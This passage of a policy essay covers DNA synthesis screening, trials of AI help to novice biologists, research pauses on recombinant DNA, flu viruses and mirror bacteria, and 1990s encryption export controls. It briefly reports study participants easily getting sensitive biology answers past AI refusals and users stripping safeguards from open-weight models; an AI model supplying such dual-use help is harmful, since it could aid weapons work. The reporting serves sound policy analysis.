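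Only Congress can extend the duty to every American supplier. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that an open letter in June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI, a think tank, helped to organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among the signers the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of companies that make DNA. Industries rarely ask for regulation, but these manufacturers already screen, and a law would impose the same cost on their competitors. Both chambers have bills. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the House version, introduced on 31 August, was still in committee, and NTI now hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress.

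Other countries are at a similar stage or behind. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments must approve before it becomes law. An international technical standard for screening exists, but no treaty requires countries to adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell in the American market. Like the chemical convention's trade limits, the rules would make it expensive to be shut out of a market. They would have less effect on a supplier that sells only in its own country.

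In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set a target of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Screening is a chokepoint only while nearly every seller cooperates, and even at 80% an attacker could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The team therefore also wants it to be hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

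### How much skill still protects

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on her study of past weapons programmes and interviews with their scientists to argue that outsiders overrate materials and underrate expertise. Living organisms behave unpredictably and react to small changes in handling, so scientists depend on tacit knowledge and on colleagues who can help when something goes wrong. Secrecy hinders both because it separates people who need to learn from one another. Even within the Soviet programme, moving production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan took several years, although the plant had written instructions and experienced staff.

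The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a sect that tried to make biological weapons before it turned to sarin, also supports her argument. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they used a harmless strain found in animal vaccines, and nobody fell ill. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 are also consistent with her argument. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested.

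These cases all predate AI systems that can answer a beginner's questions. Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had already eroded part of the tacit-knowledge barrier, and AI might erode more of it. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quotes the open letter of June 2026, whose signers saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers would "meaningfully erode". Researchers have used harmless tasks that require some of the same skills to test whether AI erodes these barriers.

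Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory had to make ordinary bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of those with o1 and one of those without it succeeded at the first attempt. Ten people are too few to show that AI made the difference, and experts helped participants who got stuck.

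Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial for the research group Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without teachers in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The AI companies' filters against dangerous biology questions were off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect.

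The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from 2025's AI models, but it cannot rule out a moderate one because so few people finished in either group. Participants with AI got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

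AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners biology problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours to work in some cases. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. The AI models often did better alone than the people using them, which suggests that the beginners did not know how to use them well.

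Together, the two larger studies seem to show that AI can supply knowledge but not practical skill, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, doubt that this explains the Active Site result. The researchers, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, 60 people with AI requested materials, but only 29 of them then worked from a plan that could have succeeded. The other plans often failed because the AI had given bad advice. Twelve of the 29 (41%) completed the task. Hands-on skill was still an obstacle for most of the 29, but poor planning had already stopped even more people. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

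This reanalysis came after the results were known, and the 29 people who had a workable plan may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general. Still, the reanalysis matters because a trial in which bad advice causes half the failures is weak evidence about models that give good advice. Nobody has published a trial of that size with models from late 2026.

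### Small groups and states

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Beginners can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has described takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to stop a small group. They favour controls that work whatever an attacker knows, such as screening. AI developers can also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, although 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information, and users can remove such safeguards from models whose parameters are public.

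Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases suggest that a small group would be more likely to fail at growing, storing and spreading the right organism than at obtaining it. None of the trials tested those later stages, or tested people with some training, who might gain more from AI than beginners do. The trials also measured individuals, while a group needs only one member to succeed, so a low individual success rate is less reassuring than it looks. If each of ten beginners had a 6% chance of completing the Active Site tasks, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would finish is about 46%. An attacker would have to do considerably more than those tasks, without a laboratory that someone else had equipped, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance of an attack.

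Screening hardly affects a state, which can make its own DNA and has enough time and money to train people, as the Soviet Union did. Lengthening a state's breakout time would mean restricting the medicine and vaccine industries that every government wants. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises policy analysts' argument that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, while other governments mostly have to deter a state. Deterrence requires them to know who is responsible, but the Sverdlovsk dispute lasted thirteen years even though the outbreak began beside a military plant.

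States also have more reason to hold back than a group like Aum did. A contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it, and a government with missiles has more predictable ways to threaten its neighbours. The convention has had to rely on these reasons since 1975, and they did not restrain the Soviet Union.

Gronvall wants governments to spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well as on screening. Unlike a nuclear explosion, an epidemic develops over weeks or months, so some of the response can come after the attack. Having vaccines sooner would reduce the harm whether the disease came from a state, a small group or nature, even if nobody had noticed preparations for an attack.

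## Pauses in biological research, early and late

Screening DNA orders hinders people who have to buy DNA because they cannot make it, while a research pause applies to experts, who already have the skill and mostly mean well. Biologists have tried pausing at three stages of progress toward a result they feared. In 1974 they paused soon after learning the method but before making the organisms that worried them. In 2012 influenza researchers paused after two teams had already made the viruses in question. Since 2024 a group of scientists has been trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which are probably ten to thirty years away.

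### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s American biologists learned to cut DNA from different species and join the pieces, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg shelved the plan when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In April 1974 he met seven other scientists at MIT to discuss the wider problem, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

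In July, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these experiments used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other recombinant work could go on.

Only a handful of laboratories had joined DNA in this way by then, though a good molecular biologist could have learned the technique within months and several groups were planning to. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had published the most practical method the year before. Cohen's laboratory also supplied a piece of bacterial DNA that others needed to use the method, so for a short time people calling for the pause also controlled access to it. Cohen asked recipients to promise not to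 put tumour viruses into bacteria.

The pause lasted seven months, until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most of them agreed to resume work with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and to put off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Depending on the risk, researchers needed anything from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory, and sometimes bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only those who took NIH money, though other agencies and many companies chose to follow them.

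The National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium "universally observed", which seems to be true of open science. Scientists earn credit by publishing, and anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have revealed their own violation. The later guidelines were broken early in 1977, when a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had destroyed the material. The breach became public only that September, even though the field was small and rivals were watching one another closely.

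The pause did not hold in secret research. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was building up the Biopreparat weapons programme, which aimed in part to use the new genetics to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The 1974 signatories had asked everyone to put off such work, among other experiments.

The fear of an accident proved largely unjustified. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that the DNA of a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious when bacteria carried it than the virus was by itself. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism of the kind discussed at Asilomar, and by the early 1980s NIH had exempted most experiments from its rules. Researchers who studied tumour viruses faced the longest delays, and some had to wait until about 1979. For everyone else the delay was short, and it came before the technology had any customers. The *Summary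 statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. The first drug made with them, human insulin, reached patients in 1982.

This is close to the easily reversible kind of restriction that David Collingridge recommended a few years later. It is weaker evidence of whether scientists would have kept to a pause that required them to give up more or had no foreseeable end.

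### Viruses that spread more easily

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The NIH funded both teams, which wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses should cause alarm. Critics feared that such a virus would escape or that someone would copy it.

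In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. An American advisory board had first asked the journals to leave out the details of the two studies, then changed its mind, and the journals had published both by June. When the researchers ended their pause in January 2013, they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. That May, a team in Harbin, China, reported hybrid bird-flu viruses that spread through the air between guinea pigs.

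The US government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a storeroom. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or transmissible. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH soon exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when a new review system replaced it, and by early 2019 the reviewers had cleared both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories to resume.

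Neither pause could recall the published methods, and the halt in American funding did not bind researchers who had other money. A partial pause still reduces the risk of an accident roughly in proportion to the work it stops. If twenty laboratories each had a 0.1% chance of an escape in any year, the chance of at least one escape would be about 2% a year. If fifteen of them stopped, it would fall to about 0.5%. A partial pause does much less to prevent misuse, because a single laboratory can make a method available to everyone by publishing it.

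The US government also relied mainly on its funding to learn what laboratories were doing, and this worked poorly. In 2016 NIH decided that the funding pause did not cover a grant for coronavirus research carried out partly in Wuhan, China, provided that the researchers stopped and reported if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that the grantee had failed to report promptly an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker. The grantee disputed this, and NIH said that the viruses involved were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. Still, NIH learned of an experiment it wanted to know about only long after it was done.

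President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025, and a permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The government could therefore no longer fund work like its own scientists' reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers classify their own projects, and an independent board reviews the doubtful cases. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern.

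The ban covers only federal funding. Institutions that take federal life-science money have to report dangerous work they do with other funds, but the government only encourages other institutions to adopt similar checks. According to the policy, stopping all such research by Americans would take a new law. The policy also forbids federal funding of life-science research in "countries of concern", which include China. This may keep American money out of risky experiments there, but it also removes the grant reports through which NIH learned of the experiment in Wuhan.

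虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over the new policy, reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could turn out too loose or too tight. Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage all infectious disease research. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended under the policy, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a further worry that the ban will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. The drawbacks of restricting this research are easier to see than they were in 1974, because it is already part of ordinary work on vaccines and drugs.

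### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses just one. Its DNA is right-handed, and its proteins are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because everything would have to reverse at once, so it could only be made in a laboratory.

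In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries, some of whom had spent years working towards mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should make them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules and might hardly react to reversed molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still grow, since some nutrients are the same in both forms. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also doubted that built-in safeguards would last, because anyone who had the bacteria could engineer the safeguards out.

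They estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it would take 10 to 30 years, and Glickstein (2026) still gave that range in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* in November 2026. Two lines of research would have to be combined, which Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, calls the ingredients and the recipe in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). Chemists can already make some mirror molecules but not the larger structures of a cell, and biologists have not yet built even an ordinary living cell from scratch.

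The warning spread quickly through scientific institutions. After a February 2025 meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers backed a call not to create mirror life. At a conference in Paris that June, the chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee said that research to create mirror life should not be pursued. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, called for clear red lines well before mirror organisms become feasible, partly because falling costs will allow more people to try to create them.

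Funders have been less uniform. Several American funders refuse to support work towards mirror life, while Britain's main public funder only lists it among topics that carry a risk of misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The EU, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The American policy of July 2026 bans federal money for creating mirror organisms, but by September no government had passed a law against creating them.

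### Choosing a stopping point upstream

A rule against finished mirror bacteria would be simple, but laboratories could lawfully do everything else first. Suppose that a team starting from today's mirror chemistry would need eight years to make one, and that a team with a complete set of mirror genes and proteins would need only one. If others took two years to notice a violation and stop it, a rule against the finished organism would fail and a rule against those components could work. Oehm's advice is that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". (Legislators who want to ban the precursors of superintelligent AI face the same choice.)

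Adamala and colleagues proposed that research stop short of a mirror organism, before anyone makes a full mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They also suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, which might serve as a chokepoint because chemists have to make them. A laboratory that wanted a whole genome would need far more of them than one testing a drug. They recommended no new restrictions on most attempts to build an ordinary cell, or on making smaller mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make good medicines.

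The mirror ribosome lies between these permitted and forbidden things. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and each is built from more than fifty proteins and several strands of RNA. A mirror version could make mirror proteins cheaply for drug makers, but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is working towards one, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2025). Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, would prefer that nobody made one but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Allowing the ribosome on that condition would bring back the problem of a line just before the bad outcome, because an outsider would find it much harder to check what a laboratory did with a mirror ribosome than whether it had one.

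Some of the objections are about timing. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that when the warning came out, the biochemist Andrew Ellington compared it to banning the transistor. Zhu (2025) notes that dozens of research groups, some of them in drug companies, have been making mirror molecules for three decades. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he and others call a broad moratorium on early research premature. Sven Klussmann, who develops drugs from mirror molecules, made a similar plea at a conference in Manchester, according to Tangermann's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

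Adamala and colleagues did not propose a broad moratorium. Their proposed limit leaves the drug research alone, and they see little use for mirror bacteria themselves, since chemists can make the same molecules in other ways. This is a weaker answer to those who defend work on the mirror ribosome, because the ribosome is both the useful tool and the dangerous step. By September 2025 Ellington himself was suggesting that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, according to *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of a workshop in Washington. Another participant still thought it too early to choose any measures.

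David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He notes that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. They also argue that nobody could treat whole ecosystems, so while Perrin may be right about some infections in people, antibiotics would not protect forests or wild animals. Researchers can test much of the disagreement with harmless mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such work. If the results are reassuring, funders can lift the restriction, as NIH did with recombinant DNA.

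The most important objection for enforcement is that the warning is vague. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, published in Issues in Science and Technology by the sociologist John Evans and four colleagues, argues that the warning left the line so unclear that a ban might either permit everything up to an almost trivial last step or forbid much of biochemistry. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the warning. The article proposes that researchers stop at agreed points, weigh the evidence and decide whether to go on. A reply in the same magazine, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, accepts this procedure for legitimate researchers but objects that it overlooks people who would deliberately break the rules. With other dangerous technologies, several layers of defence can limit the damage such people do, but a mirror organism might be impossible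 to contain once released.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Evans and colleagues describe how honest scientists could identify the point where research should stop, while their critics want that point set early enough that a dishonest scientist would still have years of difficult work to do. The American policy does little to meet either aim. It names only the creation of mirror organisms, and its review of doubtful cases covers experiments that experts think have a real chance of producing a forbidden result. Making a mirror ribosome alone probably would not qualify. Meanwhile, permitted research on ordinary artificial cells will keep reducing the work needed to make a mirror organism, which is why Adamala and colleagues want the stopping points reviewed regularly.

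### Costs, defectors and visibility

| | Recombinant DNA | More transmissible viruses | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position when the pause began | Method about a year old, feared organisms not yet made | Viruses already made, methods published within months | At least a decade away |
| Cost | Seven months for some experiments, several years for tumour-virus work | A year for influenza researchers, three years for eleven American projects, more since 2025 | Small so far, larger if the line includes the ribosome |
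| Who could have defected | A few laboratories, and secret state programmes | Any advanced virus laboratory with other funding | Nobody yet |
| What made compliance visible | A small field and the need to publish | Grant applications and reports | Funding decisions now, perhaps purchases of mirror ingredients later |

The 1974 pause and the 2012 influenza pause both asked researchers to wait for a set of rules, after which most of them could go back to work. Few people have a reason to defect from a pause like that. The restriction on mirror bacteria has no planned end, so at present it depends on how little anyone wants them. Influenza research has always been in more demand, because the forbidden experiments overlap with useful ones and a researcher who stops may fall behind a rival abroad.

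A rule against mirror life also needs wider coverage than either of the others. Stopping most laboratories was worthwhile in 2012 because each one that stopped reduced the risk of an escape. A mirror organism might spread everywhere and resist every remedy, so a single laboratory that carried on could cause a catastrophe even if all the others complied. The restriction has held so far, but nobody is yet able to make such an organism.

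## Export controls on cryptography

Anyone with a computer can copy an encryption program in seconds, whereas making a mirror bacterium would take years of laboratory work. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits, can read it. Intelligence agencies depend on reading other people's messages, and for decades the British and American governments tried to keep good encryption from spreading. At first they relied on secrecy, and later they pressured academics and controlled exports. The United States dropped most of its export controls in January 2000.

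### The secret discovery of public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, which could mean sending a courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private. Only the private key can decrypt the message.

James Ellis thought of public-key encryption in 1969 at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, but could not find a way to do it. *Non-secret encryption*, named after GCHQ's term for the technique, reports that a young recruit, Clifford Cocks, found one in November 1973. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson devised another in 1974, according to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997.

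Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's. A year later, three researchers at MIT announced RSA, which was essentially Cocks's method. Secrecy had kept the working methods from the public for two to four years, and the idea for about seven. Britain seems to have gained little from its lead. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* relays a report that GCHQ hesitated to use the technique because it was unsure the technique was foolproof.

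GCHQ had tighter control than any treaty could provide, since everyone who knew the method worked for the government. But it could not stop outsiders from discovering the method independently. Diffie and Hellman needed only mathematics, so GCHQ could not rely on the scarcity of a material, as the planners of 1946 could with uranium. Diffie and Hellman also had a practical reason to look, because computer networks were beginning to connect strangers who shared no secret key.

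American officials then tried to influence what academics published. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing papers on cryptography could break the export laws. Hellman presented his group's papers anyway. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew both within months after protests. From 1981 researchers could voluntarily send the NSA their papers for review before publication. In 1989 the agency objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet, which made it impossible to withdraw.

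### Encryption as a munition

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested, describes the export controls at their height. American law classed most encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA examined their products first. The controls were meant to delay the use of strong encryption around the world and to give the government a way to learn about commercial products and influence their design. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to many messages and wanted to postpone the loss.

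Under a 1992 agreement with software publishers, companies could export mass-market programs much more easily if the encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Products for bank transactions could use keys of any length because officials thought the financial system needed the protection. The study committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and suspected it was a political compromise.

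The government also controlled some programs that contained no encryption, if they had a "socket" where a customer could plug it in. This restricted near-threshold capability, much like the proposal to stop mirror-life research before anyone makes a full set of components. It also hindered ordinary engineering. Programmers like to build software from interchangeable parts, but one large company told the committee it was reluctant to do so in case its product failed the export review.

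In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting files and email. It was soon on the internet and in use abroad, and from 1992 it had 128-bit keys. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into a computer.

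The Clinton administration tried to allow strong encryption and still be able to read the messages. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock a chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Companies could have exported products that used the chip, but few customers wanted a telephone that the American government could listen to. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

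The National Research Council's committee opposed promoting such schemes aggressively, Tech Monitor reported. The administration continued with a milder version. From late 1996 it let companies export programs with 56-bit keys, but they had to submit a plan for products with a recovery feature, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. This feature would let someone other than the user unlock the data.

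Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 to challenge the controls, after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, and an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the case produced no binding appeals ruling.

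The new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, let American companies sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to customers in most countries. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still examined products before sale, required reports on exports, and kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

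### What each extra bit is worth

Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can try every possible key. Each added bit doubles the number of keys, because the new digit can be either 0 or 1. Going from 40 bits to 56 means sixteen doublings:

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

A 56-bit key therefore takes 65,536 times as many trials as a 40-bit key.

The 40-bit limit soon looked weak. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations for eight days to decrypt an order form sent through the exportable version of Netscape's secure web connection. The following January an MIT undergraduate did the same, also in eight days, on a single $83,000 graphics computer.

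The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, lasted longer. Officials maintained that breaking it would take networks of computers costing many millions of dollars. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, disproved this with a machine it had built in less than a year for under $250,000. An ordinary personal computer controlled a large array of custom chips, which together tried 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. Most of the money went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus, so a second machine would have cost less.

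The table shows how long the student's computer and EFF's machine would need to try every key of a given length. On average, a search finds the key halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | Student's computer, 1996 | EFF's machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | about 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years | about 10²⁰ years |

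EFF was somewhat lucky in 1998, finding the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. In January 1999 it broke another 56-bit key in nearly 23 hours with the help of a worldwide team, according to EFF (1999).

Using a 128-bit key instead of a 56-bit one hardly slows a computer down, but it multiplies an attacker's work by 2⁷². A programmer who could write a 40-bit product could write a 128-bit one with little extra effort, so the permitted technology was almost at the threshold. Some customers could even keep the weak product, because Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold software that rerouted the traffic of 40-bit browsers through its own 128-bit encryption.

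### What buyers could get elsewhere

An export control achieves little if foreign customers can buy an equally good product from another country. Both sides in the 1990s debate therefore argued about foreign availability, and researchers tried to measure it.

Critics of the controls relied on a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, which had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The National Research Council's committee was cautious about this figure, because the company had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products and relied on brochures for the rest. When the committee read some of the brochures and manuals, it found serious mistakes, such as a British product that accepted a one-character key. But the committee had no reason to think specialised American security products were any better on average.

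It considered another difference more important, namely that most of the foreign products only encrypted data. People use such products less often than encryption built into their email program or browser, which very few foreign companies offered. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption.

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the company's survey in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They posted requests for information to internet mailing lists and newsgroups, searched the web, and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers with longer keys than DES. Part of the increase may reflect better searching, and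 a count of products does not show how many people used them. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for some of the work.

The survey also describes companies that gained customers because of the controls, which is better evidence than the count. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided. An official advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* credits the 1999 survey with "arguably" leading to changes in the rules, though the Bernstein case and lobbying by software companies were pushing the government in the same direction.

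*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, which suggests that foreign supply outlasted the controls. The researchers collected most of the products from readers of a popular security blog, then searched app stores and other lists. The foreign total is lower than in 1999, but neither survey was complete, and by 2016 a customer anywhere could download a product made anywhere else. The 2016 survey also includes an example of how hard it would be to remove a program from circulation. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program with public source code, abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it in three separate versions.

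### Whether the controls failed

In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe called the controls futile because strong encryption was easy to get abroad. That judgement is fair if the aim was to deny encryption to determined users. The National Research Council's committee agreed that some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice, and that major powers made their own.

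But the officials' stated aim was delay, and an intelligence agency benefits whenever someone doesn't bother to encrypt. The committee agreed with supporters of the controls that they had slowed the use of encryption worldwide by more than a trivial amount. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, the controls kept strong encryption out of much of what they exported, and foreign companies had not yet filled the gap.

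Export controls also slowed the spread of strong encryption inside the United States, although Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength. Foreigners could download Netscape's free browser too, so the download had to contain the weak version of its encryption. Far more Americans used the download than the boxed version, which had stronger encryption. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products sold at home.

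The length of the delay is harder to determine. Few people used encryption in the mid-1990s even where they could easily get it, and the committee could not separate the effect of the controls from lack of interest. Slow adoption after 2000 suggests that lack of interest and inconvenience mattered more. In early 2017, seventeen years after the rules changed, only about half of the web pages that Firefox users loaded came over an encrypted connection. Engineers might still have built encryption into more of the internet's basic software in the 1990s if they had been free to export it. On this evidence, the controls probably held back strong encryption in mass-market products for several years but stopped very few people who were looking for it.

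The cost to American companies is equally uncertain. The committee put the affected market at anywhere from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions.

### FREAK and Logjam

The controls caused one harm that appeared only long after they had ended. To comply, engineers in the 1990s built two grades of encryption into the software that protects web connections. At the start of each connection, the browser and the website's server agreed on which grade to use. The weak "export-grade" option was no longer needed after 2000, but many operators left it on so that their servers would still work with old software.

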